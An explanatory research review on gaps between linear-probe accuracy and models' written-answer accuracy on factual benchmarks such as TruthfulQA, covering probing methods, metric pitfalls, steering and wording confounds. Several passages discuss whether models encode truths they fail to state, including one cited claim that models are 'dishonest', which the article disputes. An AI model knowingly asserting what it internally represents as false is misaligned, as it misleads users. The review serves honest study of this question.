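# Gaps between probe accuracy and generated-answer accuracy on factual questions

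## What is compared when a probe is said to beat the model's own answers

When a language model answers a factual question wrongly, its internal vectors may still contain enough information to separate the right answer from the wrong one. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that takes one of these vectors as input and predicts whether an answer is correct. On several sets of factual questions, the probe is right more often than the model's written answers, and researchers interpret the difference as a gap between what the model encodes and what it writes. The size of that gap depends heavily on which tasks they compare and what unit they use.

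Three papers from 2022 shaped this question. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) measured how much a model's output improves when the same model picks the best of several attempts. Later papers call this difference the generation-discrimination gap. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) asked models to judge their own sampled answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022) searched a model's internal vectors, rather than its output, for a direction that separates true from false answers to yes-no questions, and did so without labels.

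Most measurements since then cover open models from 2023 to 2025 with at most 9 billion parameters, so they describe small models of that period.

### From a question to a written answer

A model first splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long vector of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This is the standard description, and *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) also uses it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the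 next token.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so a question always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a thousand runs on one question can produce hundreds of different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

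Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model generates answer *a* when asked question *q*:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer's *i*-th token and $a_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. Researchers can compute this number for any string, including one the model has never produced. Longer answers tend to score lower because the product has more factors below 1, so some studies also report the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

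Greedy decoding does not always produce the answer with the highest P(a|q). Suppose a model gives the first name "John" a probability of 0.6, split evenly between two surnames, and gives "Mary" 0.4, with only one possible surname. Greedy decoding picks "John" first and ends up with a full name that has a probability of 0.3, although the full name starting with "Mary" has a probability of 0.4. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found a small effect of this kind in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer with the highest P(a|q) answered 22.3% correctly. So some of the improvement over greedy decoding that a study credits to a probe might be possible without access to hidden states.

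P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the reply "True" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues offered the letters A for correct and B for incorrect, and normalised the probability over those two letters. P(a|q) and P(True) are both external scores, meaning that they use only output probabilities. A score that uses hidden states is an internal score.

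### How researchers build a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general idea: train a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations. When the property is correctness, the experimenter runs a question and an answer through the model as one text, stores the hidden state of a single token at a single layer (most often the last token of the answer), and attaches a label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. After doing this for some hundreds or thousands of answers, the experimenter fits a logistic regression:

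$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

The hidden state *h* has a few thousand entries in models of this size, θ is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting changes only θ and *b*, not the language model.

Nobody knows beforehand which layer carries the clearest signal, so researchers typically fit one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on held-out questions, which are used neither for fitting nor for the final test. *LUMOS* (October 2026) still fits a logistic regression to the last token's hidden state at each layer and selects the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

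The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer in full sentences and compared probes at different token positions. On trivia questions, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, probes reached an AUROC of 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the last token of the answer itself (the "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut).

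The choice of training answers can also teach a probe something other than correctness. If an experimenter labels whatever the model writes, most correct examples will come from questions the model handles well and most wrong ones from questions it handles badly, so the probe may learn to recognise easy questions. If the wrong examples are instead invented by hand or by a template, the model may assign them low probability, and the probe may learn probability instead of correctness. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. They kept each greedy answer as the positive example and sampled at temperature 2 until the model gave a wrong answer to the same question. They did not check whether the risks they describe would have arisen in their data, so the design is a precaution.

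All of these probes are trained on labels, which gives them an advantage over the model's output. For this reason, Burns and colleagues treated a logistic regression on labelled data as a ceiling for their unsupervised method. When a supervised probe beats P(True), part of its lead could come from training on a few thousand examples of the task, which P(True) does not use.

### Five tasks that share the word "accuracy"

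Studies in this area set at least five different tasks, and a score that looks impressive on one can be mediocre on another.

| Task | What counts as success | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an answer | The written answer agrees with the gold answer, the one the dataset records as correct | No fixed level; near 0 when the possible answers are very many |
| Labelling one answer | The label "correct" or "wrong" is right | 50% if half the answers are correct; otherwise a constant label scores the share of the larger class |
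| Ordering two answers, one of them correct | The correct answer scores higher | 50% |
| Ordering all answers to one question | K: the share of correct-wrong pairs in the right order. K*: every correct answer stands above every wrong one | K: 0.5. K*: 1/*n* for one correct answer among *n* |
| Choosing one answer from a pool | The top-scoring answer is correct | The share of correct answers in the pool |

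Generation accuracy measures how often a model answers open questions correctly, while probe accuracy measures how often a probe assigns the right yes-or-no label. Subtracting one from the other mixes scales, because a blind guess at a yes-or-no label is right half the time and a blind guess at the name of somebody's spouse is almost never right. Some open questions are also easier to guess than others. Gekhman and colleagues avoided asking for capitals because there are only about 200 of them, and asked about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels instead.

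Labelling a statement as true or false also requires different information from generating an answer. A classifier can reject a wrong answer even if nothing in the model indicates the right one. Gekhman and colleagues make this objection to earlier probing work, and add that success at labelling single statements might reflect the model's uncertainty more than the facts it stores.

Labelling answers also requires a cut-off, the score above which an answer counts as correct. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports a verification task on which the difference between the model's raw scores for YES and NO ordered valid and invalid items well, with values between 0.887 and 0.980, but its yes-or-no verdicts were unreliable because a constant offset shifted them all to one side. A trained probe learns its cut-off from the labels, so it can beat the model's verdicts without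 ordering the answers any better. In the yes-no experiments of Burns and colleagues, shifting the cut-off alone raised the average accuracy of the model's output from 62.8% to 67.2%. A probe does not have this advantage on the ordering tasks, because they need no cut-off.

A method that chooses among sampled answers can be right only if at least one sample is correct. The share of questions for which this holds is called coverage, and it is the highest accuracy such a method can reach. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, with 1,000 samples per question, coverage was 44.3%, while a random pick from the samples was right 13.3% of the time. Probes are usually compared with greedy decoding, though Orgad and colleagues, who chose among 30 samples, also compared their probe with a random pick and with majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer.

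### Easy questions and correct answers

AUROC is a ranking measure, but most studies compute it over answers pooled from many different questions. A score can then get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions, each with ten responses. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. Pairing every correct response with every wrong one across both questions gives 100 pairs. The correct response scores higher in 81 pairs, ties in 18, which count half, and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 0.9. Within either question, all responses have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same question.

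Real probes can behave similarly. In the trivia experiment by Orgad and colleagues, a probe at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 at the last generated token. Such a probe gives every possible answer to a question the same score. That score can reflect the question or the model's general chances of answering it correctly, but the probe would do no better than chance at ranking two answers to the same question.

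Saunders and colleagues measured discrimination by letting a model choose between its own attempts at the same question, partly because accuracy across questions would also reward a discriminator for recognizing that a question is difficult. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) turned this idea into a metric called within-question discrimination. It takes pairs of responses to the same question, one correct and one wrong, and measures how often the correct one gets the higher confidence. K applies the same kind of count to all correct-wrong pairs for a question, then averages over questions. K counts ties as failures, so a constant score gets a K of 0, while a random one gets 0.5.

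Within-question measures create a selection problem because they need at least one correct and one wrong answer per question, and a model often produces only one kind. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* excludes the questions where this happens. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was correct, but inserted the gold answer for the 64% of questions where the model never sampled it. Their K therefore covers many questions, mostly hard ones, that a stricter filter would remove.

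### Why raw accuracy fails on sampled answers

Wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1 in the pool that Gekhman and colleagues collected. A classifier that always outputs "wrong" would be right about 98.4% of the time on this pool without ever identifying a correct answer. A probe that identifies some of the correct answers could be far more useful, even if its accuracy were only 97%.

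The paper's check on grading also provides a real example of this. For the questions about spouses, Gekhman and colleagues calculated how plain string matching against the gold answer would have graded the samples. String matching missed four out of five correct answers (its recall was 19.5%), mostly because a correct name can take several forms, but its accuracy was still 99.12%.

The ratio of 60 to 1 seems to count distinct strings rather than samples. The three models together produced about 315,000 graded answers to the spouse questions, or 200 to 250 per question for each model, far fewer than the 1,000 samples. This would explain how a random pick can be right 13.3% of the time when only one string in 61 is correct, because a model that produces the correct answer to a question at all presumably produces it repeatedly.

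Ranking answers within a question avoids the imbalance, but different summaries of the same ranking can disagree. For example, if a question has one correct answer and 60 wrong ones, and a score ranks the correct answer seventh, the correct answer beats 54 of the 60 wrong ones, so K is 0.9. K* is 0 because six wrong answers rank above the correct one. Reranking returns the top-scoring answer, which is wrong. If the cut-off for labelling an answer correct lies just below seventh place, 55 of the 61 labels are right, an accuracy of 90.2%, compared with 98.4% for always outputting "wrong".

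### Three different figures of 40%

A rise from 20% to 25% is a gain of 5 percentage points and a relative gain of 25%. Papers on probes use both measures and do not always specify which. The figure "40%" appears three times in two of the most prominent papers, each time for a different quantity.

Li and colleagues report a 40% difference between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The difference is in percentage points, and it compares labelling supplied answers with writing new ones. It is unclear which two measurements produced the figure. Their best probe on a single attention head (one component of a layer) labelled 83.3% of held-out answers correctly, and the model's written answers were truthful 31.6% of the time, a gap of 51.7 points. Using the model's multiple-choice accuracy of 25.7% instead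 would make the gap wider. The baseline for the probe is also fairly high, because TruthfulQA has on average 4.1 false and 3.2 truthful answers per question, so a classifier that always outputs "false" would be right about 56% of the time.

The 40% that Gekhman and colleagues report in their abstract is the relative difference in K between the probe and the best external score, averaged over their models and kinds of question. The probe and the external scores are tested on the same task with the same candidate answers, which makes the comparison much cleaner. But the absolute difference in K can't be worked out from the percentage alone. The relative difference is 40% if the external K is 0.50 and the internal K is 0.70, but also if they are 0.60 and 0.84. The relative difference also varies widely between models, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

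The same paper reports another 40% figure, for accuracy that sampling cannot reach. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12.1% (the mean of the three models' separate gains). When Gekhman and colleagues added the gold answer to every pool that lacked it, the probe chose correctly on 32.0% of questions, a relative gain of 52.7% over greedy decoding. The 40% figure is about the difference between these two relative gains. The difference in accuracy is 8.3 percentage points, which can't be gained in practice because adding the gold answer requires already having it. Relative to the probe's 23.7%, those 8.3 points would be a gain of 35%.

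## Probes that judge supplied answers to misconception questions

Li and colleagues measured the 83.3% probe accuracy on *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions, which include what happens if you walk under a ladder and which blood type makes the best CEOs. A model that imitates human text will tend to repeat the popular falsehood. The best model Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

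Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers. Li and colleagues joined each answer to its question, producing 5,918 question-answer pairs labeled true or false. They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, and recorded the model's activations at the last token.

Li and colleagues fitted each linear probe to the output of a single attention head rather than to the full hidden state. Attention heads are components that work in parallel within a layer and bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head produces a short vector, which the layer maps into the hidden state and adds to it. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there were 1,024 probes, all fitted on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, many probes did no better than chance. The best one, for the 18th head in the 14th layer, labelled 83.3% of these held-out pairs correctly.

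The 83.3% is probably a little too high because it is the highest of 1,024 scores, and the same held-out pairs were used to choose the best head and to score it. With about 1,180 pairs, the sampling error on one score is around 1 percentage point, so choosing the highest score can't have added more than a few points.

The written answers differ from the probe in prompt and grading as well as in task. For the written answers, Li and colleagues told the model to read each question literally and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, then gave it six example questions with answers. The text used for the probes included neither the instruction nor the examples. The model answered by greedy decoding, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 graded 31.6% of its answers as truthful, which a human check suggested was slightly too high. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the benchmark's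 main score multiplies the truthful share by the share of answers that are informative, which gives 30.5%.

The paper defines probe accuracy as "selecting an answer using a classifier", but the 83.3% figure is the probe's accuracy at labelling answers one at a time. In a forum post about the work, Li and colleagues compare "upwards of 83%" with 30%, which doesn't explain the paper's 40% gap either.

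### Converting labels into choices

A probe and a model's output can be compared directly on MC1, a multiple-choice task in TruthfulQA. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that each question offers one true answer and four or five false ones. The original scoring computes the log-probability of each answer separately and takes the highest as the model's choice. Using this method, Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B was right on 25.7% of questions, compared with 17 to 20% for random guessing.

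How often would a probe that labels 83.3% of single answers correctly put the true answer first? This can be estimated with some assumptions. Suppose that the probe's scores for true answers and for false answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, that their means lie *d* standard deviations apart, that the cut-off is halfway between them, and that the scores of different answers are independent. Labelling accuracy is then Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 83.3% gives *d* ≈ 1.93. The probability that the true answer outscores *m* false ones is

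$$P(\text{true answer first}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-d)\,\Phi(x)^m\,dx$$

where φ is the normal density. This comes to 91% against one false answer, 77% against four and 74% against five. (*No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes MC1 as having four or five options in total; with only three false answers the figure would be 81%.) So the probe would choose correctly on roughly three quarters of the questions, and the model's output chose correctly on about one quarter.

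On this estimate, the like-for-like gap is around 50 points, which is coincidentally close to the 51.7 points from subtracting two different kinds of measurement. The 40% in the paper may also have come from some kind of selection test, since 74% minus the 31.6% of written answers that were truthful is about 42 points, but the paper reports no such test.

The independence assumption is clearly wrong. Many false answers to the same question are paraphrases of each other, so their scores should rise and fall together. The true answer then has fewer independent alternatives than the formula assumes, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would be too high if part of the 83.3% doesn't carry over to new questions, which is a real concern given how the data may have been split (see below).

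The 25.7% also reflects the choice of questions. Li and colleagues used the same ranking by output probability on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, with one correct answer and one plausible false answer written by GPT-4. There LLaMA-7B chose correctly 89.6% of the time. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, it got 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. How well output probability identifies the correct answer therefore depends on the questions and the false alternatives, and on TruthfulQA the false alternatives are things people often write.

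### Measuring both on the same multiple-choice task

*Representation Engineering* (2023) reports MC1 results for output scores and hidden-state scores on three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat. Its hidden-state method puts an answer into a template that asks how truthful the answer is, then takes the hidden state of the last token. Using a small set of examples, the method computes differences between pairs of these hidden states and finds the direction along which the differences vary most. An answer's score is the position of its hidden state along that direction.

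The examples came from one of three places: 50 items from ARC, a set of science exam questions; five items that the 13B model generated; or the six examples in TruthfulQA's standard prompt, each paired with a false answer from the 13B model. A few more examples determined the layer and which end of the direction meant "true". None of this used TruthfulQA's own labelled answers, so the method, unlike a probe trained on the benchmark, couldn't learn peculiarities of how those answers are worded.

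The paper also includes a second output score. The model is prompted to describe how truthful an answer is with one of seven expressions, each assigned a value between −1 and 1. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the model's probability for each expression.

| LLaMA-2-Chat | Output: most probable answer | Output: model rates each answer | Hidden state: range over three example sets |
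|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The best hidden-state score beats choosing the most probable answer by 28, 18 and 40 points on the three models. It beats the models' own ratings by 27, 4 and 11 points, though on the 13B model one of the three example sets did slightly worse than the ratings. So for the two larger models, about three quarters of the apparent gap disappears when the output score also comes from asking the model whether the answer is true. The ratings are the fairer comparison because the hidden-state method also uses a prompt about truthfulness.

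The 7B model is the exception. Its ratings were barely better than its log-probabilities, while its hidden states did about as well as the 13B model's. A small model may encode more than it can express, or it may just handle a seven-point verbal scale badly. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

*Representation Engineering* attributes the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. This seems too strong. Ranking answers by log-probability measures how likely the text is, and a popular misconception can be likely text even for a model that would label it false when prompted. The 70B model did label many of them false when prompted. Its results show that the likeliest answer to these questions is not always the true one, which Lin and colleagues built the benchmark to demonstrate.

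The hidden-state scores of 50 to 70% are also lower than the 75% estimated for Li and colleagues' probe. The models differ, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled TruthfulQA answers should outperform a direction found from a handful of outside examples, so the lower scores are compatible with the estimate but don't confirm it.

### Steering the model with the probe's findings

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses when it writes. To find out whether activations related to truth affect the output, Li and colleagues changed them during generation. They took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, moved each head's output along a "truthful" direction θ:

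$$x_l^h \rightarrow x_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h$$

Here $x_l^h$ is the vector from head *h* in layer *l*. The standard deviation of these vectors along the truthful direction, $\sigma_l^h$, sets the unit, and α is the strength, which they set to 15 after trying a range of values. In the comparison where they used 5% of the questions to find heads and directions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. (Adding a few example questions to the prompt did slightly better on both.)

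Steering along random directions had almost no effect, with 31.2% of answers true and informative, compared with 30.5% without steering. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found a similar contrast in two later models, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B. Adding a truth direction raised their multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA by 6.6 points on average, while a random direction added 0.1 and 0.4 points. The effect of steering therefore depends on the direction, and activations correlated with truth have some causal influence on what these models write.

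Li and colleagues found that steering worked best along a direction other than the one the probe had learned. They compared several directions with two-fold cross-validation, finding directions on one half of the questions and testing them on the other, then swapping the halves. Moving activations along the probe's weights raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 34.8%. Moving them along the line from the average activation of false answers to that of true answers raised it to 42.3%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points between runs. They concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be the one that causes truthful text.

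Steering also barely changed the multiple-choice score. The score rose from 25.7% to 25.9% in the 5% comparison, and reached 28.8% with the best direction under cross-validation. If the intervention had made the information the probe uses available to the model's output, the score should have risen much of the way to three quarters. Instead, LLaMA-7B wrote many more truthful answers but ranked supplied answers about as badly as before.

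The answers that Li and colleagues published for one cross-validated run suggest part of the explanation. Some TruthfulQA questions describe a person, such as the mystery novelist Hillary Waugh, who shares a first name with somebody more famous. Steering changed the answers to eight of 23 such questions from false to true, according to the automatic grader. None of these eight answers names the right person. The steered answer is "The answer is not known" for Waugh and "I have no comment" for the politician Bill Haslam, and most of the others are statements about the more famous namesake.

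Steering did correct misconceptions in other answers. Asked what happens if you place a mirror by your bed, the model wrote "You will see a ghost" without steering. With steering, it wrote that mirrors reflect light and do not affect sleep. The 13-point gain therefore includes corrected misconceptions, evasive answers and answers to a different question, so it doesn't measure how much hidden knowledge steering recovered.

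Stronger interventions had more effect on multiple choice. *Representation Engineering* steered LLaMA-2-Chat with honesty directions extracted from general instruction data. Adding a fixed direction raised MC1 accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7B model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13B model. Computing a new shift for each input, from the difference between prompts for a truthful and an untruthful answer, raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0% but took more than three times as much compute. The 13B result matches the best hidden-state score, so the output can be as accurate as the hidden states in at least one model, though the method runs extra prompts and does not simply amplify what a probe found.

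### Shared questions and telltale wording

Li and colleagues describe their 4:1 split as random but don't state whether it kept all answers to one question on the same side. For the steering experiments, they did divide the data into halves by question. TruthfulQA has about seven reference answers per question, so if they split the question-answer pairs at random, nearly every held-out answer had other answers to the same question in the training set.

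Many of these reference answers are paraphrases, included to cover the different ways a model might phrase a response. A probe trained on one version of "breaking a mirror brings bad luck" with the label "false" could label another version correctly without any general ability to recognise falsehoods. It is unknown how much, if anything, this adds to the 83.3%, but rerunning the test with whole questions held out of training would show it.

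Paraphrases cause a separate problem when a model sees all the options together. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. Options that mean the same thing can't be the single correct answer, so picking the odd one out works well. TruthfulQA's developers responded with a two-choice version and argued that earlier results were probably valid, since nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original task. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing is much easier with two choices.

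This trick can't explain the gap that Li and colleagues found, because they applied both the probes and the log-probability scoring to one answer at a time.

The form of a single answer can still indicate whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer in the two-choice version by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average token length and how varied its words are. A logistic regression on these features, without the question or any language model, labelled 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. They kept both answers to a question in the same fold, so this result doesn't depend on questions shared between training and test data.

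Negation was the most useful cue. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is natural, because the right response to a question that assumes a myth is often "no" or "nothing happens".

A fair baseline for a TruthfulQA probe is therefore closer to 69% than to 50%, about 14 points below the best probe of Li and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the two-choice version pairs each true answer with a false one chosen to be similar in format and length where possible, so the 5,918 original pairs could contain stronger cues. The six features are also unlikely to capture every cue in the wording.

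Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA seem to pick up these cues. Namjoo and colleagues built a test of 131 misconception questions in which the false answer has the negation, hedging and extra length, and the true answer is a plain assertion. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on TruthfulQA was right on 26.7% of this test, far below chance. Training it instead on 476 question pairs from which they had removed most of the cues raised its accuracy to 45.0%. The same change raised the accuracy of a ModernBERT-based classifier from 61.8%, already above chance, to 73.3%. Classifiers evidently differ a lot in how much they depend on wording, so a high TruthfulQA score does not rule out this dependence in any particular probe.

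Namjoo and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Chandak and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It chose correctly 83% of the time, nearly the same accuracy as the best probe of Li and colleagues. This doesn't show that its choices depended only on the answers' wording, because many TruthfulQA answers are complete statements, and a model can judge "Rainbows do not have a taste" without seeing the question.

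### Newer models

Probe scores on TruthfulQA have hardly changed since 2023, at least for models of this size. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested linear probes on 4-bit, instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes labelled 80.0 to 82.5% of answers correctly, with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.915. Under the normal model used above, Li and colleagues' 83.3% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.914.

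Aiersilan instead used 400 answers, one true and one randomly chosen false answer per question, and probed the full hidden state at the last token. The test set was 20% of the data, or about 80 answers, so an accuracy of 81% has a sampling error of more than 4 points. The scores come from the layer with the highest AUROC averaged over three runs, which biases them somewhat upward.

The paper describes a split balanced by class but doesn't mention grouping by question, so the two answers to a question could be divided between the training and test sets. This is less worrying than in the larger dataset because each question has one true and one false answer. A probe that memorised a question with the label "true" would get the other answer wrong, so overlap might even lower the score.

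Aiersilan also tested methods that sample several new answers to a question and measure how much they agree. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.541. These methods don't use the supplied answer, so they can't distinguish true and false answers to the same question. Aiersilan therefore attributes the result to the protocol rather than to a weakness in the methods.

How much a probe can improve on surface features of the wording depends on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, Aiersilan's probes scored well above the 0.715 that Namjoo and colleagues got from six surface features. On HaluEval, which pairs questions with correct and deliberately hallucinated answers, the probes reached 0.997 to 0.998, but the surface features alone reached 0.973, mainly because the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. The near-perfect HaluEval scores are therefore much weaker evidence that the probes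 detect truth than the lower TruthfulQA scores.

Model outputs improved while probe scores stayed flat. *CHAIR* (2025) reports MC1 accuracies of 41% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, taking the most probable answer as the model's choice, up from 25.7% for LLaMA-7B. Aiersilan probed the same version of Mistral. Applying the earlier calculation to that probe's accuracy and AUROC gives an estimate that it would rank the true answer above four false ones on 71 to 75% of questions. The estimated gap is therefore around 25 points, half the gap for LLaMA-7B.

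Even that estimate may be too large. *CHAIR* trained a classifier on labelled questions to choose among the MC1 options, and it raised accuracy from 48% to 53% for Mistral and from 41% to 51% for Llama. These results come from choices on the actual task and are far below the estimate. The method differs from a linear probe on a hidden state, so a better classifier might do better. But labelling answers one at a time may also overstate how well a probe can choose between them, which would make the estimate too high. On MMLU, a broad exam benchmark that doesn't target misconceptions, the same approach raised accuracy by 0 to 3 points.

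## Probes and outputs choosing between the same two answers

The fairest way to compare a probe with a model's output is to give both the same question and the same two answers. No grader then has to decide whether a freely written answer matches the reference answer, and guessing gives 50% accuracy for both if the two answers are correct equally often.

With two options, exactly one method is right whenever the probe and the output disagree, so the gap is the share of questions that only the probe gets right minus the share that only the output gets right. A gap of 4 points could mean that only the probe is right on 4% of questions and only the output is right on none, or that these shares are 14% and 10%.

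The design doesn't remove the advantage that a probe gets from labelled training examples. Burns and colleagues tried to remove that as well.

### Finding a direction without labels

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" ($x^+$) and one ending in "No" ($x^-$), and takes the hidden state of the last token of each. A probe could easily detect which ending a text has, but that would be useless, so CCS subtracts the average hidden state of the "Yes" texts from each of their hidden states and does the same for the "No" texts.

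A linear probe then converts each hidden state into a probability *p* that the text is true. CCS has no labels to fit, so it looks for weights that minimise this quantity, averaged over all questions:

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, since "Yes" and "No" can't both be true or both be false. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so the second term rewards a low probability for one of the two texts. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. After training, the answer is "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

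The loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that labels every true text false and every false text true gets the same loss as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels in principle, but in their evaluation they scored both versions of the probe against the test labels and kept the better one.

They tested six models on ten datasets, with about nine prompts per dataset. One of the models, T0, had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. These are the accuracies for the other five:

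| Model | Output, with cut-off adjusted | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS was more accurate than the output by an average of 4 points, but by slightly under 2 points without T5. It was also less sensitive to prompt wording, with an average standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the output.

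The probe trained without labels beats the output by 4 points, and the one trained with labels beats it by 16.5. Both probes use the same hidden states, so much of the supervised probe's advantage in this experiment depends on knowing the right answers to the training questions. The labels help to locate the information, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they supply it.

Very few of these datasets test factual recall. Four ask for the sentiment or topic of a text, two ask whether one text supports or answers another, and two ask for the more likely continuation of a story or event. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning. Only BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions from search queries, resembles the factual questions in other probing studies. RoBERTa and DeBERTa don't write answers, so their "output" comes from a classifier that Burns and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence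 follows from another.

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly while leaving their knowledge intact. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should then give more wrong answers, but a probe that detects what the model encodes shouldn't be affected.

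The accuracy of UnifiedQA's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8% when it used hidden states from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the text. With hidden states from the decoder, which writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the output did.

The test is much less informative for the other models. T5 and T0 lost 2 to 3 points, DeBERTa lost less than 1, and RoBERTa and GPT-J improved. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, a forum post about the paper, points out that the prefix didn't harm nearly all the models, so the test gives little evidence that CCS is robust.

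It is also unclear whether the incorrect answers in the prefix lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and they suggest that the unusual format may have been the cause. So the experiment shows that hidden states can remain informative when a prompt disrupts the output, but not that a model encodes the truth while imitating falsehoods.

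Another of their tests produced a larger gap by deliberately making the output uninformative. They placed the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of a prompt, before the product review it described, and used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. CCS identified the right sentiment 93.7% of the time and the output 71.6%. There was no reason to expect the model's output to express the answer at the position where they read it, so a gap of 22 points can come purely from reading the output in the wrong place.

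### What the direction represents

In the 2023 forum post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. The results confirmed one of the main claims, that a single CCS probe trained on all these datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each.

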